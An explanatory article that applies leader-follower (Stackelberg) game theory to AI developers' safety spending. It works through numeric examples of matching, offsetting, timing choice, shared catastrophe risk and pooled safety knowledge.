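# Leader-follower commitment in AI safety investment when rivals do not match it

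## What is a leader-follower game in safety investment?

A leader-follower game is a model in which one party chooses first and the others see that choice before making their own. Economists also call it a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, the German economist who described it in 1934. Here the parties are companies that develop advanced AI, and each chooses how much to spend on lowering the risk from its own systems. The company that commits first is the leader. The followers can then raise their own spending, cut it or leave it unchanged, so the leader has to anticipate those reactions when choosing how much to spend.

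Suppose there are two AI developers, A and B. Safety work takes chips, staff and time that A could use to compete. Chips that are running safety tests cannot train the next model during those hours, and a researcher who is looking for dangerous behaviour in a finished model is not building a better one. If A delays a release by three months for testing, it loses three months of sales and perhaps its place in the race. *Safety effort* is the money, compute (processing capacity) and staff that a firm uses, and any delay it accepts, to lower the risk from its AI systems. *Restraint* is narrower and means developing capabilities more slowly than the firm otherwise would. A developer with spare cash can hire fifty safety researchers without showing any restraint.

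*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level. Safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI.

A alone pays for its safety effort, but other firms share the protection. Dziuda points out in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's summary of the research for general readers, that a catastrophe would hit every firm, including those that had stayed out of the race. So when A makes its systems safer, B becomes safer too without paying anything. Economists call this a *spillover*, the direct effect of one firm's effort on another firm's payoff. The public also gains, but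 it is not a player in the game, and A takes that gain into account only if something, such as a law or a customer's preference, gives it a reason to.

The "leader" is the firm that commits first. The firm ahead in AI capability is the *front-runner*, the firm behind is the *laggard*, and either can be the leader. For example, a laggard that binds itself to a safety budget before the front-runner has settled on one is the leader. The phrase "leading AI lab" usually means the front-runner, whether or not it commits first.

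### Solving a game in which one firm moves first

In economics, a game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player in every possible outcome. A payoff is a number that is higher for outcomes the player prefers. A firm's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In a *simultaneous game*, each firm chooses without seeing the others' choices. The game still counts as simultaneous if firm B decides a month after firm A without knowing what A chose.

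The standard prediction for such a game is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. The game theorist Roger Myerson (2009) gives the basic reason for trusting this prediction in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*. If everyone expected a different outcome, at least one player would do better by departing from it, so the players could not all keep expecting it.

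We use *backward induction* to solve a game in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. We first work out how the second player would respond to each possible opening move, then find the opening move that leads to the best outcome for the first player.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* applies the method to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two suspects can each confess or refuse. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both refuse and 2 if both confess; if only one confesses, that one gets 4 and the other gets 0. When they choose simultaneously, both confess. Suppose instead they agree that Player I will refuse first, in plain view, and that Player II will then do the same. Player II still does better by confessing, getting 4 rather than 3 if Player I has refused, and 2 rather than 0 if Player I has confessed. Player I can foresee this, so his real choice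 is between getting 0 by refusing and 2 by confessing. He therefore confesses, and the outcome is the same as when they choose simultaneously.

With other payoffs, moving first can change the outcome a great deal. Myerson describes a game in which two players approach each other in either a friendly or an aggressive way. Two friendly players get 50 each and two aggressive ones get 20 each. If they differ, the friendly player gets 0 and the aggressive one gets 40. When they move simultaneously, the game has a friendly equilibrium, an aggressive one, and a third in which both players randomise, so they may end up in the aggressive one, which is worse for both than the friendly one. If player 1 instead moves first and player 2 sees the move, player 2 answers friendliness with friendliness, since 50 beats 40, and aggression with aggression, since 20 beats 0. Player 1 is then choosing between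 50 and 20, so player 1 chooses friendliness and the aggressive equilibrium is eliminated.

The two games differ in how the second player responds. The second prisoner confesses whatever the first one did, while Myerson's player 2 copies player 1. A first move changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival's best response depends on that move.

### Where the model comes from

The mathematics behind leader-follower games began in 1838 with the French mathematician Augustin Cournot's *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth*. Cournot imagined two owners of identical mineral springs who supply the same market. Each sells the quantity that earns him most, given what the other sells. They adjust their quantities in turn, by smaller and smaller amounts, until they reach the point where their response curves cross. That point is a Nash equilibrium, which Cournot described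 more than a century before Nash. Cournot also saw that both owners could earn more by acting together as a monopoly, but he thought the arrangement would not last without "a formal engagement", because either owner could gain for a while by changing his output.

In *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (1934, English translation 2011), von Stackelberg returned to Cournot's two sellers and examined what happens when one knows how the other will respond and sets his own output accordingly. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, says in an endorsement of the book that the model anticipated subgame perfect equilibrium, the modern concept behind backward induction, in which every player's plan must be the best one available from each point in the game onwards. Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, describe the leader's strategy as "the best response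 to the best response". They apply the model to AI, but their leader and follower are a regulator and an AI company, in either order, rather than two developers.

Cournot and Stackelberg both wrote about output. When one spring owner sells more, the price falls and the other owner loses, but when A spends more on safety, B normally gains. Textbook results about who profits from moving first in a market therefore have to be worked out again for safety.

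The model also assumes that the leader's choice is final. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He gives the example of a buyer who wants to pay 16,000 dollars for a house that is worth 20,000 to him. The seller knows this value, so has no reason to believe the buyer when he says he will go no higher. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay at most 16,000 or forfeit 5,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than 21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The buyer gains from the bet because the seller can see that he is bound by it, and must accept 16,000 or lose the sale.

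Schelling says the commitment must be irrevocable, and the other side must be able to see and understand it; otherwise the buyer gives up his flexibility for nothing. Even the bet can fail, since the seller might pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. The buyer can pledge his reputation instead, but this works only where outsiders can observe both the original offer and the final outcome. Myerson records that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who did much to turn Nash's idea into the standard tool of game theory, later credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

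In this game, a *commitment* is a choice the leader cannot profitably undo after the follower has responded. A developer that announces a safety budget but could profit by quietly cutting it next quarter has not made a commitment. Game theorists call promises that nobody can enforce "cheap talk".

But Schelling's buyer is an imperfect guide to AI developers. The essay deals with bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other. The buyer commits to paying less, while a safety leader commits to investing more, which a follower might take as a reason to invest less. Schelling also recognized that going first can be a disadvantage. He remarks that price leadership, where one firm in an industry sets its price and the rest follow, may be "an unprofitable distinction" that small firms evade and the large one has to take on.

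### A worked example

A small algebraic example makes these ideas precise enough to calculate with, and the same example serves in later sections. Call the two developers $i$ and $j$, and their safety efforts $s_i$ and $s_j$. Neither effort can be below zero. Firm $i$'s payoff is

$$s_i + s_j + c\,s_i s_j - \frac{s_i^2}{2}$$

and firm $j$'s is the same with the letters swapped.

The first term is what firm $i$ gains from its own effort, one unit of payoff for each unit of effort. The second is what it gains from its rival's effort, at the same rate, because a disaster at either company would hurt both. The last term is the cost of firm $i$'s effort, which it bears alone. Because effort is squared in this term, each further unit costs more than the one before. The first safety researchers cost little, but the last ones have to be moved off the project that brings in the money. The term with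 $c$ captures how the two efforts interact. If $c$ is positive, effort by firm $j$ makes firm $i$'s effort more valuable. If $c$ is negative, it makes firm $i$'s effort less valuable, and if $c$ is zero, it doesn't change the value of firm $i$'s effort.

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. The units are arbitrary, and none of the values come from data on AI companies. The example has no prize for arriving first, so it has no front-runner, and it leaves out everyone outside the two firms.

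To find firm $i$'s best response, compare the benefit and the cost of a little more effort. An extra unit brings in $1 + c s_j$, the direct gain plus the interaction with whatever the rival is doing. It costs $s_i$, since the cost rises with the effort already made. Firm $i$ goes on adding effort until the two are equal:

$$s_i = 1 + c\,s_j$$

If the right-hand side is negative, the firm makes no effort at all.

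In the simultaneous game both firms satisfy this equation at once. Because they are identical, they choose the same level $s$, where $s = 1 + cs$, so $s = 1/(1-c)$. This is 2 for $c = 0.5$, 1 for $c = 0$, and about 0.67 for $c = -0.5$. Cournot's process, in which the firms take turns responding to each other, converges to the same level. If $c = 0.5$ and firm $j$ starts at 0, firm $i$ chooses 1, firm $j$ responds with 1.5, firm $i$ moves to 1.75, and both approach 2. With $c = -0.5$ the sequence is 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625, alternating above and below 0.67 as it converges.

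Both firms could do better than the equilibrium. At $c = 0$, each makes an effort of 1 and gets a payoff of 1.5. If both made an effort of 2, each would get 2. But a firm whose rival is at 2 would get 2.5 by dropping back to 1, so neither stays at 2 unless something holds it there. The spring owners had the same problem sustaining their monopoly.

The number $c$ is also the slope of the best response, the amount by which a follower changes its effort when the leader adds one unit. *Matching* means that a follower raises its effort because the leader did. Matching is full at $c = 1$, where the follower adds a full unit for each of the leader's, partial between 0 and 1, and absent at 0. When $c$ is negative, the follower offsets the leader by cutting its own effort. The simultaneous game has no equilibrium at $c = 1$, because each firm would always want to be one unit above the other, so full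 matching serves only as an upper limit here.

| Slope $c$ | Kind of matching | Follower's reaction to one more unit from the leader | Effort of each firm in the simultaneous game | Payoff of each firm in the simultaneous game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | partial | adds 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | absent | no change | 1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | offsetting | cuts 0.5, until it reaches zero | 0.67 | 0.89 |

The firms' safety efforts are *strategic complements* if more effort by one makes more effort by the other worthwhile, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes less effort by the other worthwhile. Here, $c$ is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. Both terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a 1985 paper by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer on how a firm's action in one market can change its competitors' strategies in another. The sign of $c$ for AI developers depends on what the safety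 effort consists of and how the firms compete.

The slope describes how firm $j$ changes its own effort when firm $i$ makes more effort, while the spillover describes how much firm $j$ gains. In all three rows of the table the spillover is positive at the simultaneous solution, so each firm would benefit if the other made more effort. At $c = 0$, an extra unit of effort from the leader adds exactly one unit to the follower's payoff, but the follower's own effort stays at 1.

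## Does the leader invest more than it would if all firms chose at once?

Suppose each firm gains from the other's safety effort, and the leader cares only about its own payoff. The leader then invests more than it would in the simultaneous game if the follower will raise its own effort in response, and less if the follower will cut it. If the follower won't react, the leader invests the same amount as in the simultaneous game.

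### The leader's condition

Write the payoff of firm $i$, the leader, as $U_i(s_i, s_j)$. In the simultaneous game firm $i$ takes $s_j$ as given and adds effort until a little more would bring no further gain, which is where $\partial U_i/\partial s_i = 0$. A leader cannot take $s_j$ as given, because firm $j$ will look at $s_i$ before choosing. An extra unit of the leader's effort therefore has a direct effect on its payoff and an indirect one, through firm $j$. Firm $j$ changes its effort by the slope of its best response, and each unit of that change is worth the spillover to firm $i$. The leader stops adding effort when the two effects sum to zero:

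$$\frac{\partial U_i}{\partial s_i} + \frac{\partial U_i}{\partial s_j}\cdot\frac{d s_j}{d s_i} = 0$$

In words, the leader's own marginal payoff, plus the spillover times the slope of the follower's response, equals zero.

Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, use this condition to compare the leader's choice with the simultaneous one. They evaluate the left-hand side at the simultaneous equilibrium, where the leader's own marginal payoff is zero by definition, so only the product of spillover and slope remains. The leader gains by investing somewhat more than the simultaneous level if this product is positive, and less if it is negative. If the product is zero, the leader has no reason to change its investment.

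The argument assumes that the leader's payoff, with the follower's reaction included, has a single peak. Otherwise, the direction that raises the leader's payoff at the simultaneous equilibrium might not lead to its best choice. The argument also assumes that the simultaneous equilibrium is unique and that a rise in one firm's action always helps the other firm or always hurts it. But the follower's response need not slope the same way everywhere, because Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann show that the slope at the simultaneous equilibrium is enough. This is useful here because a rival might plausibly match a modest safety budget and ignore a huge one.

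The spillover that enters the condition runs from the follower, B, to the leader, A. A's safety work may protect B enormously, but a profit-seeking A gives B's gain no weight because it is not part of A's payoff. A invests more as leader only because B's reaction to its investment benefits A.

The sign of the product depends on two things, so there are four cases. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann give a standard economic example of each.

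| | Follower matches (complements) | Follower offsets (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm gains when the other does more | Leader does more. Example: prices of competing but different products | Leader does less. Example: private contributions to a public good |
| Each firm loses when the other does more | Leader does less. Example: military spending by enemy countries | Leader does more. Example: output in Cournot's market |

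Safety effort belongs in the upper row, in the left column if $c$ is positive and in the right column if it is negative.

### Output, speed and investments made in advance

In the textbook model, the leader sells a product, and it sells more than it would if both firms chose at once. Suppose Cournot's two spring owners have no production costs and the price is 12 minus the total quantity they sell. When they choose simultaneously, each sells 4 at a price of 4 and earns 16. If one commits first, he sells 6 and the other responds with 3. The price falls to 3, so the leader earns 18 and the follower 9. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Oligopoly with Identical Goods but with a First-Mover* explains the result by the follower's downward-sloping response, which means that the follower wants to sell less when there is already a high quantity on the market.

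Each spring owner cuts his output by half a unit for every unit the other adds. The safety example has the same slope, $c = -0.5$, yet its leader does less than in the simultaneous game. The leading spring owner sells more because he wants his rival to sell less, whereas the leading AI developer does less safety work because it wants its rival to do more. The usual result that Stackelberg leaders do more is therefore reversed for safety when rivals offset the leader's investment.

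Racing speed belongs in the lower row because its spillover is negative. When B develops AI faster, A is less likely to be first and faces a higher risk of catastrophe. If a faster leader provokes a faster follower, speeds are complements and the leader goes more slowly than it would in the simultaneous game. If a faster leader discourages the follower, speeds are substitutes and the leader goes faster, to push the rival out of contention. Restraint is the opposite of speed, so the conclusion matches the one for safety effort. A leader shows extra restraint when its rival would ease off too, and less when the rival would use the opening to catch up.

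An older model of research races fits the case of complementary speeds. In *A Two-Stage Model of Research and Development with Endogenous Second-Mover Advantages*, Reinganum (1985) found that the leader invests less than each follower in both the research stage and the development stage. This compares the leader with the followers, not with what it would invest if all firms chose at once. Over the two stages, the leader still expects more revenue than each follower. The firms also leave a gap between finishing research and starting development, which Reinganum counts as one source of inefficiency, though some of that gap might be worthwhile if the product could cause a catastrophe.

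Firms often commit by building something beforehand. A developer might set up a large testing facility this year to make its safety work cheaper next year, when both firms choose their efforts at the same time. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, gave the resulting strategies the names that economists still use. A "fat cat" overinvests in something that makes it a less aggressive competitor, because its rivals will then compete less aggressively too. A firm with a "lean and hungry look" underinvests in such things, because its rivals would take advantage of a less aggressive opponent. A "puppy dog" stays small to avoid provoking its rivals, and a "top dog" builds up its strength to make them retreat.

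A testing facility is a soft investment in this sense, because the safety effort it makes cheaper helps the rival. The developer overbuilds it if efforts are complements (the "fat cat" strategy) and underbuilds it if they are substitutes. A cluster of chips for training the next model is a tough investment, which the developer underbuilds if speeds are complements ("puppy dog") and overbuilds if they are substitutes ("top dog"). Earlier studies had mostly looked at how a firm can deter potential entrants, and they stressed excess capacity. Bulow and colleagues looked at established competitors and reached a similar conclusion to the one here, finding that firms hold back on investment in fixed costs when their strategies are complements.

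Von Ungern-Sternberg points out in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs* that the classification assumes the early investment has no direct effect on how the rival responds. If it does have one, knowing whether the later choices are complements or substitutes is not enough to determine whether the firm overinvests. Safety research can easily violate this assumption. If A develops a better test for dangerous behaviour and publishes it, B's own testing becomes cheaper, and B may do more of it even though it would have cut back in response to A's effort alone. The slope in the leader's condition therefore has to include every effect of the leader's move on the follower's choice.

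### The worked example with a leader

The example can now be solved with firm $i$ as leader. The follower's best response is $s_j = 1 + c\,s_i$. Putting this into the leader's payoff leaves an expression in $s_i$ alone:

$$1 + (1 + 2c)\,s_i - \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - c^2\right)s_i^2$$

This is highest at

$$s_i = \frac{1 + 2c}{1 - 2c^2}$$

| Slope $c$ | Leader's effort | Follower's effort | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Simultaneous game: effort of each | Simultaneous game: payoff of each |
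|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 8.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

At $c = 0.5$ the leader doubles its effort, from the simultaneous level of 2 to 4. At 2, a little more effort has almost no direct net effect on the leader's payoff. But the follower adds half a unit for each unit the leader adds, and a unit of the follower's effort is worth 2 to the leader at that point, so the leader gains 1 per unit of its own effort through the follower's reaction. The leader stops at 4, where another unit would lose it 1.5 directly and gain it 1.5 through the follower. Total effort rises from 4 to 7.

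Both firms are better off, but the follower gains 4.5 and the leader only 1, because the follower benefits from the leader's 4 units and invests only 3 itself. A profit-seeking leader never does worse than in the simultaneous game, because it could always commit to the effort it would choose there, and the follower would then respond with its own simultaneous-game effort. The leader may still do worse than the follower.

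With weak matching, the leader gains very little from committing. At $c = 0.1$, its effort is 1.22, against 1.11 in the simultaneous game. Its payoff rises by about 0.006, while the follower's rises by 0.126, some twenty times as much. So if A expects only slight matching, almost any drawback of making the commitment binding, such as legal fees or lost flexibility, would deter it.

At $c = -0.5$ the leader commits to no safety effort, so the follower makes more. The leader's payoff rises from 0.89 to 1 and the follower's drops to 0.5. Total effort falls from 1.33 to 1, because the follower makes up only half of what the leader withdraws. People outside the two firms are worse off than if neither had led. A developer might do this by permanently moving its safety staff to other work, assuming its rival is too worried about a disaster to do the same. The leader's effort falls to exactly zero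 because of the chosen numbers; at $c = -0.1$ it would fall only from 0.91 to 0.82.

The formula for the leader's effort breaks down once $c$ reaches about 0.71, because matching is then so strong that the follower's reaction makes every further unit worthwhile and the leader would never stop investing. This happens because the model assumes a straight-line response. A real rival runs out of money or staff at some point, and the slope of its response then falls to zero.

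In two of the three rows, the leader would gain by changing its investment after the follower has chosen. At $c = 0.5$, the follower chooses 3 and the leader's best response is 2.5, so cutting back from 4 would raise its payoff from 5 to 6.125. At $c = -0.5$, the follower chooses 1 and the leader would do better to invest 0.5 than zero. A follower that expects the change will not respond to the announced level, so the leader's choice has to be a commitment in Schelling's sense.

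### What unmatched effort buys, and who pays for it

So far the leader has cared only about its own payoff in the table, which we will now call profit. Some AI developers might value safety beyond its effect on profit, because their founders care about it or their charters require it. We now suppose that such a firm leads with an effort of 2.

At $c = 0$ the follower stays at 1, so the leader's entire increase adds to total effort, which rises from 2 to 3. The leader's profit falls from 1.5 to 1, while the follower's rises from 1.5 to 2.5.

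At $c = -0.5$, the follower's effort drops to zero. The leader's effort rises from 0.67 to 2, but total effort rises only from 1.33 to 2, because half of the leader's additional effort replaces effort the follower would have made. The leader's profit falls from 0.89 to 0, while the follower's rises to 2. The leader's loss comes from the cost of its own effort. At this slope, a firm that already makes an effort of 2 gains nothing from its rival's effort, so the leader's profit would be zero whatever the follower did. The follower's withdrawal hurts the public, which gets only half the extra protection the leader paid for.

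So unmatched effort can still improve safety. If the follower ignores the leader's extra effort, the total rises by the full amount, and if the follower offsets half of it, the total still rises. The leader pays for the increase, and a competitor that cuts its own effort can spend the savings on capabilities, which the example leaves out. Adding the two efforts together also assumes that a unit of work reduces risk equally at either firm. If the main danger comes from the less careful firm, efforts of 2 and 0 may be worse than 0.67 at each, even though the total is higher.

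The profit the leader gives up to raise total effort depends heavily on the slope $c$. Suppose the leader starts from its most profitable level and wants to raise total effort by one unit. At $c = 0.5$ this costs it 0.11 in profit, since the follower supplies a third of the unit. At $c = 0$ it costs 0.5. At $c = -0.5$ it costs 1, because the leader has to add two units to raise the total by one. A developer willing to sacrifice a fixed amount of profit for safety can therefore raise total effort by far more if its rivals match it.

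When efforts are substitutes, even a firm that cares about safety may invest less when it goes first, if it expects its rival to make up part of the difference. Suppose firm $i$ values each unit of total effort at one unit of payoff, in addition to its profit. At $c = 0$ it chooses 2 whether or not it goes first. At $c = -0.5$ it chooses 2 in the simultaneous game and its profit-seeking rival chooses 0. As leader it would choose only 1, because the rival then contributes 0.5. Total effort falls from 2 to 1.5, but firm $i$ prefers this outcome by its own standards because it earns a profit of 0.75 instead of 0. The earlier leader, which stays at 2 when its rival offsets its effort, must value each unit of total effort at two units of payoff, or else care about its own conduct for reasons other than the total.

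### Which firm would choose to go first?

The model so far assigns the role of leader to one firm. Real developers can decide when to commit, and whether they want to go first depends on how the leader's payoff compares with the follower's. Esther Gal-Or compared the two in *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages* (1985). A firm has a first-mover advantage if it earns more as leader than as follower, and a second-mover advantage if it earns less.

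Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, showed that when two identical firms move in sequence, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would have earned in the simultaneous game. The proof requires a single symmetric equilibrium and a payoff that, for a firm playing its best response, either always rises or always falls as the opponent's choice increases. In the worked example, the follower earns 8.5 and the leader 5 at $c = 0.5$, while at $c = -0.5$ the follower earns 0.5, less than the 0.89 from simultaneous play. In a 2003 version of the paper, von Stengel remarked that this makes the choice of timing difficult, because identical firms want the same role.

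Hamilton and Slutsky (1988), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly Games*, published as an article in 1990, turned the choice of timing into a game of its own. Each firm first announces, at the same moment as the other, whether it will act early or late, and it has to keep to the announcement. If both say early or both say late, they play the simultaneous game. If one says early and the other late, the early firm leads. The payoffs at $c = 0.5$, with A's listed first, are:

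| | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| A early | 4, 4 | 5, 8.5 |
| A late | 8.5, 5 | 4, 4 |

If B waits, A does better to lead, with a payoff of 5 rather than 4. If B leads, A does much better to wait. There are two equilibria in which one firm leads and the other follows. Both firms prefer either of these to simultaneous play, but each prefers the one in which the other leads.

There is also an equilibrium in which each firm randomises, going early with a probability of 2/11, or about 18 percent. Exactly one firm leads about 30 percent of the time, and both wait about two-thirds of the time. So two developers could each be willing to lead if necessary, and usually neither would. They would then play the simultaneous game and get 4 each, which is less than the 5 either could have had by going first while the other waited.

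At $c = -0.5$ the payoffs are:

| | B early | B late |
|---|---|---|
| A early | 0.89, 0.89 | 1, 0.5 |
| A late | 0.5, 1 | 0.89, 0.89 |

Here the firms' efforts are substitutes, and A and B each do better by committing early, whatever the other does. Each wants to do little and leave the work to the other, so both commit early and end up choosing simultaneously. Total effort is then 1.33, compared with 1 if one of them had committed first, so the public is better off when neither firm manages to lead.

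Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann prove that, in general, complements give two equilibria with a leader and substitutes give simultaneous play, whether each firm gains or loses from the other's action. For output, the usual case of substitutes, *Stackelberg versus Cournot equilibrium* (1999) confirms that simultaneous play predominates under fairly weak conditions on demand and costs, although a leader emerges naturally in some restricted cases. In the experiment reported in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, however, a substantial share of the subjects chose to produce in the second period, although theory implied that both firms would produce in the first.

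AI firms are not identical, and their differences can determine which one leads. Suppose B's effort becomes more worthwhile when A does more, while A's becomes less worthwhile when B does more. If both gain from each other's effort, Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann show that A will lead and B will follow. A knows that B will respond by doing more, so A does more than it would if both chose at once. A also wants to avoid following, because B would do less as leader to get A to do more. B is willing to follow, and both firms are better off than if they chose at once or B led.

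The advantage of following can also disappear when firms differ enough. Amir and Stepanova, in *Second-mover advantage and price leadership in Bertrand duopoly*, found that in price competition a firm with a large enough cost advantage over its rival earns more by going first. Prices, like matched safety efforts, are normally complements with positive spillovers, so the preference for following among identical developers at $c = 0.5$ may not hold when one developer can do safety work much more cheaply than the other.

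Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann also apply their theorem to contests for a fixed prize, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. Such contests are closer to a race in speed. The favourite is the side whose chance of winning is above one half when both choose simultaneously. It wants to try harder when the underdog does, while the underdog wants to reduce its effort when the favourite tries harder. The theorem implies that the underdog will go first, which Baik and Shogren had already found for this contest in 1992.

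For example, suppose the prize is worth 16 and each unit of the front-runner's racing effort counts three times as much as a unit of the laggard's. In the simultaneous game, both spend 3. The front-runner wins with a probability of 75 percent and has an expected payoff of 9, while the laggard's is 1. If the laggard goes first, it commits to spending only 1.33. The front-runner sees the weaker challenge and cuts its own spending to 2.22. The laggard's expected payoff rises to 1.33 and the front-runner's to 11.1. If the front-runner goes first instead, it spends 5.33, which is just enough to make the laggard give up. The front-runner's payoff is then 10.7 and the laggard's is zero.

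The laggard therefore wants to go first whatever the front-runner does, and the front-runner is content to wait, since 11.1 is the best it can get. Total racing effort falls from 6 to about 3.6, with the laggard holding back first. This contest includes no catastrophe, so the firms slow down only to save money. The laggard's chance of winning also falls, from 25 to 17 percent. A company whose investors are paying for a chance at first place may find that harder to accept than the arithmetic implies.

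## What decides whether rivals match, ignore or offset the leader's effort?

A follower reacts to the leader's effort only if that effort changes the value of the follower's own next unit of effort. The cross-effect $\partial^2 U_j/\partial s_j\,\partial s_i$ measures how firm $j$'s marginal payoff from its own effort changes when firm $i$ does a little more. In the worked example, the cross-effect was $c$. As in that example, the follower matches the leader's effort if the cross-effect is positive and offsets it if the cross-effect is negative.

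The interaction between real AI developers could come from at least four sources. The firms may share the danger, share what they learn about safety, compete to be first, or sell to customers who care how safe the product is. If these enter a firm's payoff as separate terms that are added together, their cross-effects also add up. A firm can therefore have one reason to match the leader's effort and another to offset it, and it responds to their net effect.

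### Shared survival

Suppose that a catastrophe at either firm ruins both, and that the two firms' failures are independent. Let $p(s_i)$ be the probability that firm $i$ avoids causing one, and $V$ what firm $i$ earns if both avoid it. Its expected payoff is

$$V\,p(s_i)\,p(s_j) - \text{cost of } s_i$$

and the cross-effect is $V\,p'(s_i)\,p'(s_j)$. This is positive because effort raises each firm's probability, so safety efforts are complements.

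Suppose A could raise its own chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 90 percent. Joint survival would rise from 40 to 45 percent if B's chance is 50 percent, and from 72 to 81 percent if B's chance is 90 percent. The same work by A adds nearly twice as much to joint survival when B is careful. A has less reason to do that work when B is reckless, because B will probably cause a disaster anyway.

The worked example at $c = 0.5$ is equivalent to a case of shared survival in which $V$ is 22.2 and each firm avoids catastrophe with a probability of 0.3 plus 0.15 per unit of effort. The payoffs in that case are those of the example plus a constant of 2. In the simultaneous game, each firm makes an effort of 2 and is safe with a probability of 60 percent, so joint survival is 36 percent. With a leader at 4 and a follower at 3, the probabilities are 90 and 75 percent, and joint survival is 67.5 percent.

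Matching is this strong only because the firms are so dangerous. If $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two risks of catastrophe, joint survival is

$$(1-r_i)(1-r_j) = 1 - r_i - r_j + r_i r_j$$

and the firms interact only through the last term. With risks of 1 percent each, that term is one in ten thousand. If B then halves its risk, A's own safety work becomes about half a percent more valuable, which no manager would notice. So a follower that thinks catastrophe unlikely will more or less ignore the leader, even though both would die in the same disaster. Shared survival produces substantial matching only among firms that believe their rivals have a good chance of failing.

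In a stricter version of shared danger, only the lowest effort counts. Varian calls this the weakest-link case in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, which studies computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. He compares it to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. Each participant has a ceiling, the most effort it would choose if nobody else were the weak point. The follower matches the leader's effort up to its own ceiling and goes no higher, so the slope of its response is 1 below the ceiling and 0 above it.

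Suppose A's ceiling is 3 and B's is 2. If they choose simultaneously, every common level of effort from 0 to 2 is an equilibrium, including no effort at all, because effort above the other's level is wasted. If A goes first, it chooses 2 and B matches. Varian shows that this is the only equilibrium when one player moves first, and it is the best of the simultaneous game's equilibria. As in Myerson's game of friendly and aggressive players, leading helps by removing the bad equilibria.

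But A can't raise B's effort above 2. If A goes to 3 out of conviction, B stays at 2 and A's third unit adds no protection. Varian finds that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as participants with differing costs join it, because the participant with the highest cost of effort sets the level for everyone. An AI industry of this kind would be about as safe as the developer with the least to gain from safety relative to its cost.

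### Pooled safety knowledge

Some safety work protects everyone regardless of who does it. A method for detecting deception in AI models, once published, may serve B as well as it serves A. If only the total matters, firm $i$'s payoff is

$$K(s_i + s_j) - C(s_i)$$

where $K$ is the value of the shared knowledge and $C$ the firm's own cost. The cross-effect is $K''$, which is negative if returns diminish. The first hundred experiments find the obvious faults, and the next hundred find fewer, whichever company runs them. When A contributes more, B's next contribution is worth less and B cuts back. The efforts are substitutes.

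How far B cuts back depends on its costs. The slope of its response is $K''/(C''-K'')$, which lies between −1 and 0 when marginal costs do not fall. If B's marginal cost rises steeply, B barely cuts back, because it was doing only the low-cost work that was worth doing. If B's marginal cost is constant, $C''$ is zero and the slope is −1, so B cuts one unit for each unit A adds.

Varian assumes constant costs, so his followers offset the leader's effort in full. Suppose A values the shared total $S$ at $4\ln S$, B values it at $6\ln S$, and each unit of effort costs 1. Alone, A would do 4 units and B would do 6. In the simultaneous game, B does all 6 and A does nothing. Nothing changes if A leads, but if B leads, it commits to doing nothing and leaves A to supply 4. B's payoff rises from about 4.8 to 8.3, while total effort falls from 6 to 4. As leader, B would do the work itself only if the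 amount it would do alone were more than about 2.7 times A's.

This is an instance of a general result that Varian published in 1994. When contributions add up in this way, the total is never higher if participants move in sequence than if they move simultaneously, and it may be lower. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, he concludes that the participant with the lower benefit relative to its cost should go first. For AI safety, this runs against the usual hope that the most safety-minded company will lead. In the example, B, the firm that cares more, does damage by leading.

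Varian's leader is self-interested. A leader that values safety for its own sake can raise the total when rivals offset only part of its effort, as in the earlier case of a leader at 2 with $c = -0.5$. Raising the total is harder when rivals offset all of it. If A commits to 3 on principle in the logarithmic example, B drops from 6 to 3 and the total stays at 6. A would have to commit to more than 6 to raise the total.

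The result also depends on the leader knowing what the follower will do. B can safely commit to nothing only because it knows that A will step in. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) considers contributors who are unsure how much the others value the common cause. Early contributors are then more cautious about leaving the work to later ones, and the expected total contribution may be higher when they contribute in sequence than when they contribute simultaneously. AI companies know rather little about how seriously their competitors take a given risk, so this exception could well apply to them. If A has seen evidence that a type of failure is dangerous, B may also infer this from A's spending and copy A's effort.

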